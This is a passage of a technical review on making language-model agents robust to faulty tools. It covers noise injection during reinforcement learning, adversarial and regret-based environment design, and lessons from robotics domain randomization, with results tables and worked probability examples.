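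Perturbing every rollout lowered the score under noise by 8.25 points, while removing the gradual increase in difficulty lowered it by only 1.5. Keeping some rollouts clean therefore mattered far more than the schedule. Even under noise, the model trained with noise in every rollout did worse than one trained without any, and barely better than the untrained model.

The researchers ran each of the delivery domain's 100 tasks four times, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is roughly two to three points. The benefit of the schedule could therefore be chance. The drop in score from perturbing every rollout is too large to be chance, unless this training run went unusually badly.

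It is less clear why perturbing every rollout did so much damage. The change removed the clean rollouts, but it also at least doubled the share of noisy ones and left only one group to compare. It may also have disabled the schedule, which depends on a gap that can't be measured without clean rollouts. A useful test would keep half of all rollouts clean but assign noise by task, so that each task's rollouts are either all clean or all perturbed. If that version worked as well as NoisyAgent, the total amount of noise would matter more than having both kinds of rollout for the same task.

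Zhou and colleagues found no harm from perturbing every training example. They trained one three-billion-parameter model only on perturbed examples and another on an even mixture of perturbed and clean ones. On clean tests, the model trained only on perturbed examples scored 64.3%, the one trained on the mixture scored 65.8%, and one trained only on clean examples scored 63.8%. These differences are well within the 6.5-point margin on each figure. However, the tasks were single-turn, and the training perturbations included changes such as typing errors and extra tools but no runtime errors. The model could still get most of the perturbed examples right, and the reward gave separate credit for the tool's name and its parameters. Perturbing every rollout is probably harmful only when it makes success rare, as it did in the delivery tasks.

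*Agent-Reflex* perturbs a quarter of its rollouts. The researchers tried other shares and report only minor changes in performance, but they don't give the scores. Their agent had practised recovery by imitation before reinforcement learning began, which may make the exact share less important.

### The same idea in a production model

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes noise training at a much larger scale. The open-weight model has 560 billion parameters, with about 27 billion active for any one token. It trained in environments from more than 20 domains, with as many as 32,000 running at once. As in NoisyAgent, the trainer measured the gap between the model's performance in perfect and imperfect environments on the same task, and made the noise harder and more varied as the model adapted. The researchers kept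 every perturbed task solvable so that the noise would not produce misleading rewards.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Adding noise to training raised scores on noisy tasks by 7.2 points on VitaBench and 4.9 on τ²-bench. Reinforcement learning without added noise lost most of its benefit when tasks were noisy. On VitaBench, for example, it raised scores by 18.6 points on clean tasks but only 7.0 on noisy ones.

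Training with noise limited how much the robustness gap grew as the model's clean performance improved, but it did not eliminate the gap. On τ²-bench, the gap was 20.0 points before reinforcement learning, 24.9 after ordinary training and 21.1 after training with noise. On VitaBench, it was 3.7 points before reinforcement learning, 15.3 after ordinary training and 8.8 after training with noise.

Meituan's results are the best evidence that the approach works beyond small models. They are not an independent replication, because several NoisyAgent authors work at Meituan. Meituan does not publish the share of perturbed rollouts, the threshold for increasing the noise, or a test of the schedule on its own. The results support adding noise but do not show which way of adding it is best.

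### Does noise also improve clean performance?

Chen, Cai and colleagues argue that training with noise improves agents even when nothing goes wrong. Compared with training on clean rollouts, NoisyAgent raised clean scores by an average of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. All 12 differences were gains, ranging from 0.5 to 3 points in individual domains. The two differences in Meituan's table were also gains, of 0.7 and 1.1 points. But the 14 comparisons come from only three pairs of models, so a few lucky training runs could explain the pattern.

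A small gain is plausible, because noise can make easy tasks informative again. Suppose an agent completes an easy refund 95% of the time. In a group of 16 clean rollouts, there is a 44% chance that all succeed, in which case the agent learns nothing from the group. If noise lowers the success rate to 80%, that chance falls to 3%. The effect reverses for hard tasks. If noise lowers the success rate from 10% to 5%, the chance that all 16 rollouts fail rises from 19% to 44%. This reversal would also fit the result of Wu and colleagues, whose model could complete only 12% of plans when reinforcement learning began.

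Setting the amount of noise for each task might therefore work better, with more on tasks the agent nearly always completes and little or none on those it usually fails. NoisyAgent adjusts the amount separately for each type of noise, but not for each task. Some other methods let an algorithm choose the faults.

Changes in the agent's behaviour may also contribute to the gain. On clean retail tasks, the eight-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 3,923 tokens outside its reasoning after NoisyAgent training, compared with 1,982 after clean training. It also made slightly fewer tool calls, 6.7 compared with 7.4. With noise, it made 11.4 calls compared with 13.7, so it was not succeeding simply by retrying more often. Chen, Cai and colleagues suggest that its fuller messages reduce the need for further calls.

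In 78% of 23 noisy retail tasks that the trained agent completed and the untrained model failed, the untrained model had gathered all the necessary information but never took the final action. After one customer confirmed the return of a keyboard and a mouse, for example, it began recommending desk lamps. The comparison does not include a model trained on clean rollouts, so ordinary reinforcement learning might also have corrected this failure.

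Other experiments showed no gain on tasks without faults. In Bench2Robust, training on faults left the smaller model's pass rate on these tasks almost unchanged and lowered the larger model's by 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues' scores without faults were too close to tell apart.

The most direct challenge comes from *Agent-Reflex*, which reproduced NoisyAgent because its trained model was unreleased, then tested the reproduction on benchmarks not used in the original paper.

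| Test without added noise | Untrained Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent, reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 71.5 |

The biggest drop on the Berkeley leaderboard, from 90.2 to 65.4, was in one of its simpler parts, where models call functions from a fixed set of written examples. On ACEBench, accuracy on single steps fell from 80.0 to 50.0, while accuracy on whole turns rose from 36.7 to 53.3. The agent seems to have become better at long interactions and worse at isolated calls.

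Narrow training alone could explain this. According to an appendix, Chen, Cai and colleagues trained on the same τ²-bench and VitaBench domains they tested on. Reinforcement learning in a few environments often weakens a model elsewhere. The reproduction's scores in the three τ²-bench domains match the published NoisyAgent scores to the last digit shown, although the researchers label the whole row as their own reproduction. They may have copied those scores from the original paper, in which case the row's scores do not all come from a single model.

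The table also lacks a model trained on the same tasks without noise. If that model lost as much on the Berkeley leaderboard, the narrow choice of tasks would explain the drop. If it lost less, the noise itself would be reducing performance in a way that tests in the training domains cannot reveal.

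## Letting an algorithm choose the faults

NoisyAgent's schedule adds noise as the agent improves, but it does not determine which calls to break. With Bench2Robust's nine kinds of fault, a ten-call refund task has 90 possible single faults and 3,645 possible pairs on different calls. An injector that draws at random will inject many faults the agent already handles. Suppose the refund agent recovers from every lookup timeout but sends a second refund after a server error. An algorithm that tracks the agent's results could inject fewer timeouts on lookups and more server errors on refunds.

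Lineage-driven fault injection also uses earlier results to choose the next fault, but it tests a system that does not learn between experiments. An agent in training changes with every update, so the algorithm has to keep revising its choices. Most of the theory on how to do this comes from work on simulated robots and mazes.

### An adversary that lowers the agent's reward

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary, a second learner that tried to push them off balance. For a one-legged hopping robot, the adversary applied a force to the foot. The researchers reasoned that differences between a simulator and the real world, such as extra friction, act on a robot like additional forces. A robot that withstands the most damaging forces should therefore cope with an unfamiliar floor.

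Let J(θ, ξ) again be the expected reward of an agent with weights θ in an environment with settings ξ, which now include everything the adversary does. The agent's objective is

max over θ of min over ξ of J(θ, ξ).

This minimax objective depends only on the worst environment, whereas domain randomization averages over environments. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Training alternates between updating the agent and updating the adversary, with the other held fixed. Even in tests without an adversary, this training produced higher average rewards than ordinary training on four of the five simulated robots, and about the same on the fifth, which was the easiest.

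An adversary with no limits will end up disabling every tool the refund agent has, because the agent then cannot complete a refund. Every rollout scores zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and the agent stops improving.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, observed this collapse with the hopping robot. They first limited the adversary to 10% of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit to 100% over 300 iterations. At full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

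Pinto and colleagues avoid the problem by capping the adversary's force. A similar cap is harder to set for tool faults, because the number of faults is a poor measure of their severity. One permanent fault in the refund tool makes the task impossible, while five lookup timeouts may require only five retries.

### Regret instead of failure

Dennis and colleagues reward the adversary for regret, the best achievable return minus the agent's return:

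regret(θ, ξ) = J*(ξ) − J(θ, ξ),

where J*(ξ) is the highest expected reward that any agent could earn in environment ξ. The agent's objective becomes

min over θ of max over ξ of regret(θ, ξ).

The table compares the two objectives in three versions of the refund task, with invented rewards.

| Environment | Best achievable | Agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup times out once | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
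| The lookup is down, but the list of orders works | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Every tool is down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary chooses the third environment, where the agent's reward is lowest, while a regret-based adversary chooses the second, where the agent can improve the most. After training raises the agent's reward in the second environment from 0.30 to 0.85, the regret there falls to 0.05 and the regret-based adversary switches to the first environment.

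The third environment has zero regret only because the agent gets no reward for stopping correctly. If an honest report of failure earned 0.3, an agent that falsely claimed success would have a regret of 0.3, and the adversary would sometimes choose this environment too.

Nobody knows the best achievable reward in advance, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, the antagonist. Their method, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

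1. The adversary chooses the settings of an environment.
2. The agent and the antagonist each attempt the task several times.
3. The trainer estimates regret as the antagonist's highest reward minus the agent's average reward.
4. It updates the agent to reduce this number, and the antagonist and the adversary to increase it.

The adversary earns no reward for an impossible environment, because both the agent and the antagonist fail in it. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, as Bench2Robust's does, the adversary earns the most from the easiest environment that the antagonist can solve and the agent cannot. The environments therefore get harder as the agent improves.

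In one experiment, the adversaries built mazes by placing walls, and the researchers tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one difficult maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained with a minimax adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained in random mazes solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five trained agents.

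Dennis and colleagues also prove that, with clearly separated rewards for success and failure, an agent with the lowest possible worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that a single agent can succeed in all of those environments, which is not true with some tool faults. Suppose a refund request without an idempotency key times out, and the request is either lost or delayed. An agent that knew which had happened could make sure that exactly one refund was sent, so the best achievable reward is 1 in both cases. A real agent sees the same error either way. If it resends with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the request is lost and q when it is delayed. The larger regret is always at least 0.5, so the adversary would keep choosing this fault long after the agent had nothing left to learn from it.

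### Replaying and editing environments

A trainer can also find useful environments without training an adversary. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, give each environment, or level, an identifier such as a random seed. In the refund shop, a level could be one task with one seed for its faults. The trainer keeps a record of the levels the agent has tried and scores each by

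S = (1/T) · Σ |V̂ₜ − Vₜ|,

where T is the number of steps, Vₜ is the reward that the model predicted from step t onwards, and V̂ₜ is an estimate based on what then happened. Levels that the agent always completes score low because the prediction is right, and so do hopeless levels, where the model correctly predicts failure. Levels that the agent has just begun to solve score high.

The chance of replaying a level is

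P = (1 − ρ) · P_S + ρ · P_C,

where P_S favours high scores, P_C favours levels whose scores are old, and ρ sets the balance. P_S depends on the ranking of the scores. At one setting, for example, three levels would have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which gives probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. The term P_C is necessary because an old score describes an earlier version of the agent. The method improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 video games.

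*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes replay as quicker to adapt than PAIRED but, unlike PAIRED, unable to create levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which gives replay a simple way to create them. After the agent trains on a high-scoring level, ACCEL makes a small random edit to the level, such as adding a wall to a maze. It then tests the agent on the edited level and keeps that level only if its estimated regret is high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built complicated mazes. Its agents solved nearly all of the test mazes by the researchers' combined measure, compared with under 80% for replay alone.

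ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes the regret only slightly. This is plausible when the edit moves a timeout from the third call to the fourth. The assumption fails when the edit turns a fault that clears after three calls into a permanent one, or moves a timeout from before a payment to after it.

*Role-Agent* (2026) uses an idea similar to replay for language-model agents. A model searches the tasks the agent has failed before and selects those most like its current failures.

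### Tasks that adapt to a language-model agent

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a language model to write tasks at the right difficulty for the agent. The simulator, as they call this model, writes a batch of task variations, and the agent attempts them. The simulator's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²),

where p̂ is the agent's success rate on the batch and β sets how sharply the reward falls on either side of 50%. They choose 50% because, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the agent's learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its true success rate. The same quantity could replace the prediction error in level replay, since GRPO does not train a model to predict rewards.

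GenEnv varies the tasks but doesn't make working tools fail. Each task comes with a description of the tools and usually a correct answer or tool call for comparison. The paper reports improvements of up to 40.3% over other models with seven billion parameters. GenEnv also beat a random control, RandomEnv, on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which is better evidence that adapting the tasks helps than the comparison with other models.

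Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, build new tasks from the agent's results during training. A language model, Kimi-K3, writes them in four ways:

- If the agent succeeds in every attempt at a task, it writes a harder version that tests the same rule.
- If the agent has failed two full groups of attempts, it finds the step where the agent goes wrong and writes an easier task about that step.
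- If the agent succeeds only sometimes, it groups the failures by type and writes new tasks that invite the same mistakes.
- It also writes tasks about rules that no training task has covered.

In one type of failure, a bank customer miscalculated their cash back and insisted on being paid more, and the agent gave in and filed a dispute. A new task might have another customer keep pressing for something the bank cannot do. The tools work normally throughout, so SENTINEL also varies tasks rather than tool faults.

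In SENTINEL's best-known result, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 25.0% to 60.8% on τ-Knowledge, a banking benchmark. Most of that gain came from earlier stages of training.

| Training | Banking, 27B | Banking, 9B | Retail, 4B | Airline, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 9.2% | 73.3% | 56.2% |
| Imitation | 48.3% | 39.2% | 75.8% | 68.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO on fixed tasks | 55.8% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
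| Imitation, then SENTINEL | 60.8% | 47.5% | 88.3% | 81.2% |

Imitation accounts for 23.3 of the 35.8 points. SENTINEL's advantage over GRPO on fixed tasks is 5.0 points. The banking percentages are consistent with a test of 120 attempts, in which five points is six attempts and the standard error of the difference is about six points. The researchers also report each model's score at the checkpoint that did best on the test tasks, which inflates the scores. But SENTINEL did better in all four comparisons, so a small benefit is likely.

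The evidence is firmer that the new tasks gave GRPO more to compare. In the airline domain, the share of groups containing both successes and failures rose from 43.0% to 56.7%. Changing the tasks throughout training also mattered. Late in training, the agent failed every attempt in 49.3% of groups on the extra banking tasks when the researchers had written them all beforehand, compared with 23.3% when SENTINEL was used.

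*SWE-growth* (2026) comes closer to fault injection, because it puts bugs into working code and uses the agent's repair attempts to choose which bugs to train on. But the agent's task is to repair those bugs, so it gets no practice at completing a different task while a tool is failing.

### Adversaries that change tool results

No published method seems to train an adversary to choose accidental tool faults for a language-model agent while the agent is learning. The closest work comes from security research, where the adversary writes malicious text. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a trained attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results while the defending agent trains against it. In *CoER* (2026), the attacker hides instructions in a tool's result and revises its next attempt based on the agent's response. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes attacker and defender training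 against each other on a larger scale.

These methods could be adapted to choose faults, but faults would teach the agent something different. Practice against hidden instructions teaches an agent to ignore orders in a tool's result, but not to check whether a harmless-looking "pending" is out of date. Of AgentSafeEvo's six kinds of attack, false information is the closest to a silent fault.

An adversary can also change when the agent receives tool results without changing their content, as in *ChronosAttack* (2026), which studies attacks rather than training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* does train on deliberately chosen failures, but in teams of agents such as robot fleets, where the fault is a malfunctioning team member. It argues that assuming random or constant failures can make a team overcautious.

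| Method | What the generator changes | Accidental tool faults in training? |
|---|---|---|
| GenEnv | Tasks | No |
| SENTINEL | Tasks, customers and records | No |
| *SWE-growth* | Bugs in the code to be repaired | No |
| *AgentSafeEvo* | Requests, tool descriptions and results | No, malicious content |
| *CoER* | Tool results | No, malicious instructions |
| *ChronosAttack* | Timing of tool results | No, an attack study |

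### Impossible and unrealistic faults

Regret removes impossible faults only if the estimate of the best achievable reward is accurate, so a direct check is safer. SENTINEL runs the correct actions in a fresh copy of the environment before it accepts a task, and a fault generator could do the same with the fault switched on. The check should not discard every fault that a model fails to solve immediately. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRADUS* that keeping only the tasks a model solves immediately biases training towards easy ones. Their method instead uses feedback from the environment to correct either the task or the proposed solution. Bench2Robust avoids the problem by deciding in advance whether a task will remain solvable.

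Even a solvable fault can be unrealistic. For example, an adversary could report "refund failed" after every successful refund and "refund complete" after every failed one. An agent could learn to reverse the messages, so its regret would be high at first, but no real shop works this way.

One remedy is to penalise the adversary for departing from measured fault frequencies. Suppose it maximises the average regret minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its choices depart from those frequencies. It then chooses each fault with a probability proportional to

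measured frequency × exp(regret / λ).

Suppose timeouts make up 99% of faults and have a regret of 0.1, while a bizarre fault makes up 1% and has a regret of 0.6. With the penalty set at λ = 0.2, the bizarre fault's share rises to 11%. Without the penalty, it would rise to 100%. GenEnv uses a similar penalty to keep its simulator close to the original model, but does so to keep training stable.

### A narrow repertoire

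Once an adversary has found one damaging fault, its training does little to push it toward others, so the agent may learn to handle only that fault. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) addresses this by training several adversaries and drawing one at random for each rollout. If the agent adapts too closely to one, another can exploit the resulting weakness. An adversary can also be too weak. According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, attackers trained with the minimax objective do not always keep improving, and the robot then overfits to a weak opponent.

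The adversary and the agent can also cycle through the same strategies. If the adversary injects stale values until the agent checks everything twice, then switches to timeouts, the agent may stop checking for stale values, and the adversary can go back to injecting them. Keeping old faults in the training mixture reduces this risk. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes a method that trains on both high-scoring and random environments. Including random environments also gives the agent some practice at faults that the adversary would never choose.

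### Luck in the regret estimate

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the antagonist's best attempt with the agent's average. This works well in a maze, but random faults can distort the estimate badly. Suppose a fault strikes half of the rollouts and ruins them whatever the agent does. An agent that succeeds in the other half has zero regret, because no agent could do better. But if the antagonist is as good and makes eight attempts, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%. The estimated regret is therefore 0.996 − 0.5 ≈ 0.5, and the adversary earns a high reward for random faults that no agent could overcome.

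A shared fault schedule prevents this. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes training in which all rollouts of a task use the same random seed for their faults, and an alternative in which each rollout has its own seed. If the agent and the antagonist in the example shared one schedule, their attempts would either all succeed or all fail, and the estimated regret would be zero.

Small samples cause errors even when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose GenEnv's simulator compares a task the agent completes 50% of the time with one it completes 20% of the time. With 16 attempts at each, the second task still has about a 9% chance of appearing at least as close to the 50% target as the first. Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of such an error shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but in this example their bound guarantees a chance below 5% only after about 220 attempts at each task. Researchers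 are still looking for better estimates of regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

### The cost of a second learner

PAIRED trains three models and needs rollouts from two of them. If both agents made 16 attempts per task, the number of rollouts would double. The adversary also learns slowly, because it gets only one regret estimate per environment. In a run the size Chen, Nguyen and colleagues scheduled, the agent would get about 45,000 rewards and the adversary about 2,800.

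Parker-Holder and colleagues call the difficulty of training this adversary the "Achilles' heel" of methods like PAIRED, and report that replay has worked better in practice. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) also notes that the equilibrium the minimax theory depends on is usually hard to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, use random perturbations instead, partly because these require no search for the worst case. They perturb the model's internal activations, not its tools.

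A developer could adapt the choice of faults without training a second model. SENTINEL uses a simple formula to divide its effort among its four ways of writing tasks, and the same formula could choose among kinds of fault. For each kind k, the trainer counts recent hits h, meaning faulted tasks with both successes and failures, and misses m, meaning tasks without both. It then computes

r_k = (h + 2) / (h + m + 4)

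P(k) = 0.9 · r_k / Σr + 0.1 / K,

where K is the number of kinds. Suppose the last 20 tasks with each fault produced 2 hits for timeouts, 14 for stale values and none for expired logins. The trainer would then inject stale values 68.8% of the time, timeouts 19.7% and expired logins 11.5%. The last term keeps every fault in use, so the trainer can notice if the agent starts to struggle with timeouts again. This method cannot invent a fault or discover a damaging combination that is not on its list, but it needs no antagonist and no rollouts beyond those already used for training.

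## How far the comparison with domain randomization in robotics holds

Domain randomization has a track record on real robots, unlike most methods for choosing faults automatically. How much developers can learn from that record about broken tools depends on why domain randomization worked.

### Random textures and random physics

Tobin and colleagues trained detectors to each locate one geometric object on a table from a single camera image. The simulated training images used flat colours, gradients and checker patterns that were not meant to look real. On 480 real photographs, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm guided by two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

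Accuracy dropped sharply when the training images had fewer than 1,000 different textures. The kind of variety also mattered. A detector trained on images without other objects was nearly as accurate as the full version when the target stood alone, with an error of 1.5 cm compared with 1.3 cm. When other objects were on the table, its error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full version.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target while 95 parameters of the simulated physics changed at random. At the start of each rollout, the simulator drew new masses for the parts of the arm, from a quarter to four times their normal values, and a new friction for the puck. The sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step.

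| Policy | Success in varied simulations | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization raised real-world success from zero to 67% among the policies without memory. Learned memory seems to add another 22 points, but with so few trials the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

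Real-world success fell from 89% to 29% when the delay stayed fixed during training, and to 25% when training left out sensor noise, even though everything else still varied. A short list of injected faults could leave similar gaps in a language-model agent's training. But the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of chips attached under the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

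### Ranges that widen as the robot improves

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand at OpenAI. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the hand had to carry them out. Instead of choosing the ranges by hand, the researchers used automatic domain randomization:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
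2. In some rollouts, the program sets one parameter to the top or bottom of its current range and draws the others at random.
3. When it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If performance is above an upper threshold, it widens the range at that end. If performance is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.
4. In the remaining rollouts, it draws every parameter at random from its current range.

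By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. NoisyAgent's schedule for tool noise is similar, but it adjusts whole types of noise rather than the upper and lower limits of each range.

The fairest test of the method used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. With equal training time, manually chosen randomization ranges gave an average of 42.5 successes in a row in simulation but 2.7 on the real robot hand. Automatically chosen ranges gave an average of 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand.

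The Rubik's cube result is harder to interpret. The best policy completed half of a full scramble in 60% of ten trials and all of it in 20%, while a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges never completed half. But the best policy had trained for months at a larger scale. With equal training, the automatic method also never completed half, although it averaged 3.8 moves instead of 1.8. The best policy also relied on sensors inside the cube. With only cameras, it completed half of the scramble in 20% of trials and never all of it.

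Starting with narrow ranges helped the hand learn. When the researchers fixed the ranges from the start, wider ranges made learning slower. They suggest that a policy may never learn a sufficiently hard task this way because it succeeds too rarely. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation for the trouble their agent had with a 10% failure rate.

*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) points out that most of these successes relied on real-world data to choose the randomization ranges. Choices tuned to one machine can also go out of date. When Akkaya and colleagues retested an older block-turning policy after changes to the hardware and the simulator, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. Developers of tool-using agents lack failure rates from production, so they have less data to calibrate with.

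### When randomization works in theory

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies when a policy trained only in simulators does well in reality, as measured by its regret in the real environment. The paper assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the simulators, and that this policy can use its whole history.

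One step of their proof shows why the choice of training environments matters so much. Suppose some policy can work out which environment it is in and adapt, so that its regret is at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average regret is also at most C. Regret is never negative, so if the real environment makes up a share p of training, then

p × (regret in the real environment) ≤ C, and the regret is at most C / p.

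With C = 0.02, an environment that makes up 10% of training has a regret of at most 0.2. At 1% of training, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing when the highest possible reward is 1. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) raises the same concern about averages in safety-critical work, where an agent may have to succeed in situations that carry little weight in training.

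The full results need three conditions:

- One of the simulators must match the real environment. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), a more recent theoretical study, makes the same assumption.
- The policy must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps. A robot arm can usually move back, but a shop cannot always recover a second refund. Robots can also break this condition, for example by dropping the cube.
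- If there are infinitely many simulators, enough of them must resemble reality, and a small change in the environment must cause only a small change in reward.

For M equally likely simulators and a rollout of H steps, Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than

D√(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits the expected number of steps between any two states. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the worst possible regret is H, so the loss per step shrinks as rollouts get longer. Policies without memory lack this guarantee, because they cannot work out which environment they are in.

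The theory explains what makes randomization work, but it gives no useful guarantee for a short refund task. Suppose there are ten environments, one without faults and one for each of Bench2Robust's nine kinds of fault. Even with D = 1, and ignoring the constant in front of the formula, the limit drops below H only after about 11,700 steps, while Bench2Robust's rollouts end after 25.

### Ranges that are too wide

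A policy trained on wide randomization ranges can be overcautious even on the normal robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), which describes this problem, recommends measuring the real system first and then randomizing only what remains uncertain.

Wide randomization ranges can also make learning fail. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that standard randomization scaled poorly in a pole-balancing task as the range of visual variations grew. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, a simulated running robot trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 did worse than robots trained against adversaries, even under its own training conditions. With friction between 0.5 and 1.5, randomization worked best. The researchers suspect that a policy can raise its average by doing well on the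 easy part of a range and neglecting the rest. A language-model agent trained with injected faults could similarly learn to handle timeouts but not stale values.

For tool faults, the setting most likely to cause overcaution is how often they occur. Suppose 90% of the shop's orders have arrived and the rest are pending. Suppose also that 4% of lookups return an old status, as in Bench2Robust, and that the old status is always "pending". When the agent reads "pending", the chance that the order has in fact arrived is

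0.9 × 0.04 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 26%.

If only 0.1% of real lookups are out of date, the chance is 0.9%. An agent that counts a wrong refusal as a loss of 1 and an extra lookup as a loss of 0.02 should check in training but not in deployment.

### Can a list of faults contain reality?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for the comparison in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*. They say agent researchers are "reinventing the wheel" by treating unreliable tools as a new problem, and they match each part of the robot's decision process with a part of the agent's. A timeout, for example, corresponds to an error in the simulated physics. They recommend randomizing faults and making them more severe as training proceeds. This is a position paper with no training experiment. Two of the researchers also worked on AgentRobustBench, so the two papers' support for the idea is not fully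 independent.

The most serious difference is that robotics researchers can vary a numerical quantity such as mass, while the faults an agent meets also differ in kind. The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, and the simulator drew masses from 0.1 to 0.4 kg, so the range included the true mass even though nobody had measured it precisely. Timeouts, expired logins and suspended accounts don't lie on such a range. If researchers haven't listed suspended accounts among the faults to inject, adding more varied timeouts and expired logins does not necessarily prepare the agent for a suspended account.

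A small change to a language-model agent's environment can also reverse the correct response. If friction rises by 1%, a robot can still use nearly the same push, but if an error message changes from "payment not processed" to "payment now processed", an agent that retries will pay twice. This breaks the condition that similar environments should give similar rewards.

However, the difference is one of degree. Some properties of tool faults do have ranges, such as the failure rate, the length of an outage, the delay before a request takes effect and the size of an error in a number. Automatic domain randomization could widen these ranges much as it widens the range of friction. Robotics simulators also leave out some real effects. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that no setting of the usual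 parameters can reproduce some of these, such as complicated friction inside a motor.

One method disturbs the forces at the robot's joints directly. At the start of each rollout, it creates a small neural network with random weights, which turns the robot's current state into extra forces. No one has to list the physical causes of the mismatch between simulator and reality, because the mismatch shows up mainly as a change in the joint forces. In experiments, a 100 kg humanoid robot trained this way was more robust to unfamiliar conditions than robots trained with existing methods.

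Tool faults also reach an agent through one channel, the text that tools return or fail to return. But this text is harder to randomize realistically than the forces applied to a robot, because a random force is physically possible while random text rarely makes a believable order record. The closest substitute for random sampling is to have a language model write the faults, which covers only the faults that model generates.

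### What the model already knows

The robot policies of Peng and colleagues started with random weights, so everything they could do came from the simulator. A language model's pretraining data includes documentation about error codes, retries and expired logins, so training on faults may bring out behaviour that the model already has instead of creating it.

If so, the comparison with robotics could be too pessimistic. Training on a few faults might lead the model to apply abilities it already has to many others, including some that are not on the list. In Bench2Robust, adding recovery advice to the prompt produced a large gain, which suggests that much of the ability exists before fault training.

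In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, runtime errors lowered the starting model's accuracy by 23.7 points. The drop was 31.5 points after reinforcement learning on clean examples, but 23.1 after the same training on examples with other kinds of perturbation. By this measure, training on perturbed examples mostly preserved robustness that clean training reduced. The model trained on perturbed examples was still about four points more accurate under runtime errors than the starting model, because its accuracy without errors had also improved.

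But existing knowledge does not guarantee the right behaviour. In experiments by Su and colleagues, small models rarely corrected their own failed calls. A model may also be able to state that databases can be out of date and still treat every record it reads as accurate. Prior training can also matter less than expected. Tobin and colleagues thought their detector would need pre-training on real photographs. Pre-training helped when simulated images were scarce, but with plenty of simulated images, a detector that started from random weights did nearly as well.

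### Variation to ignore and variation to act on

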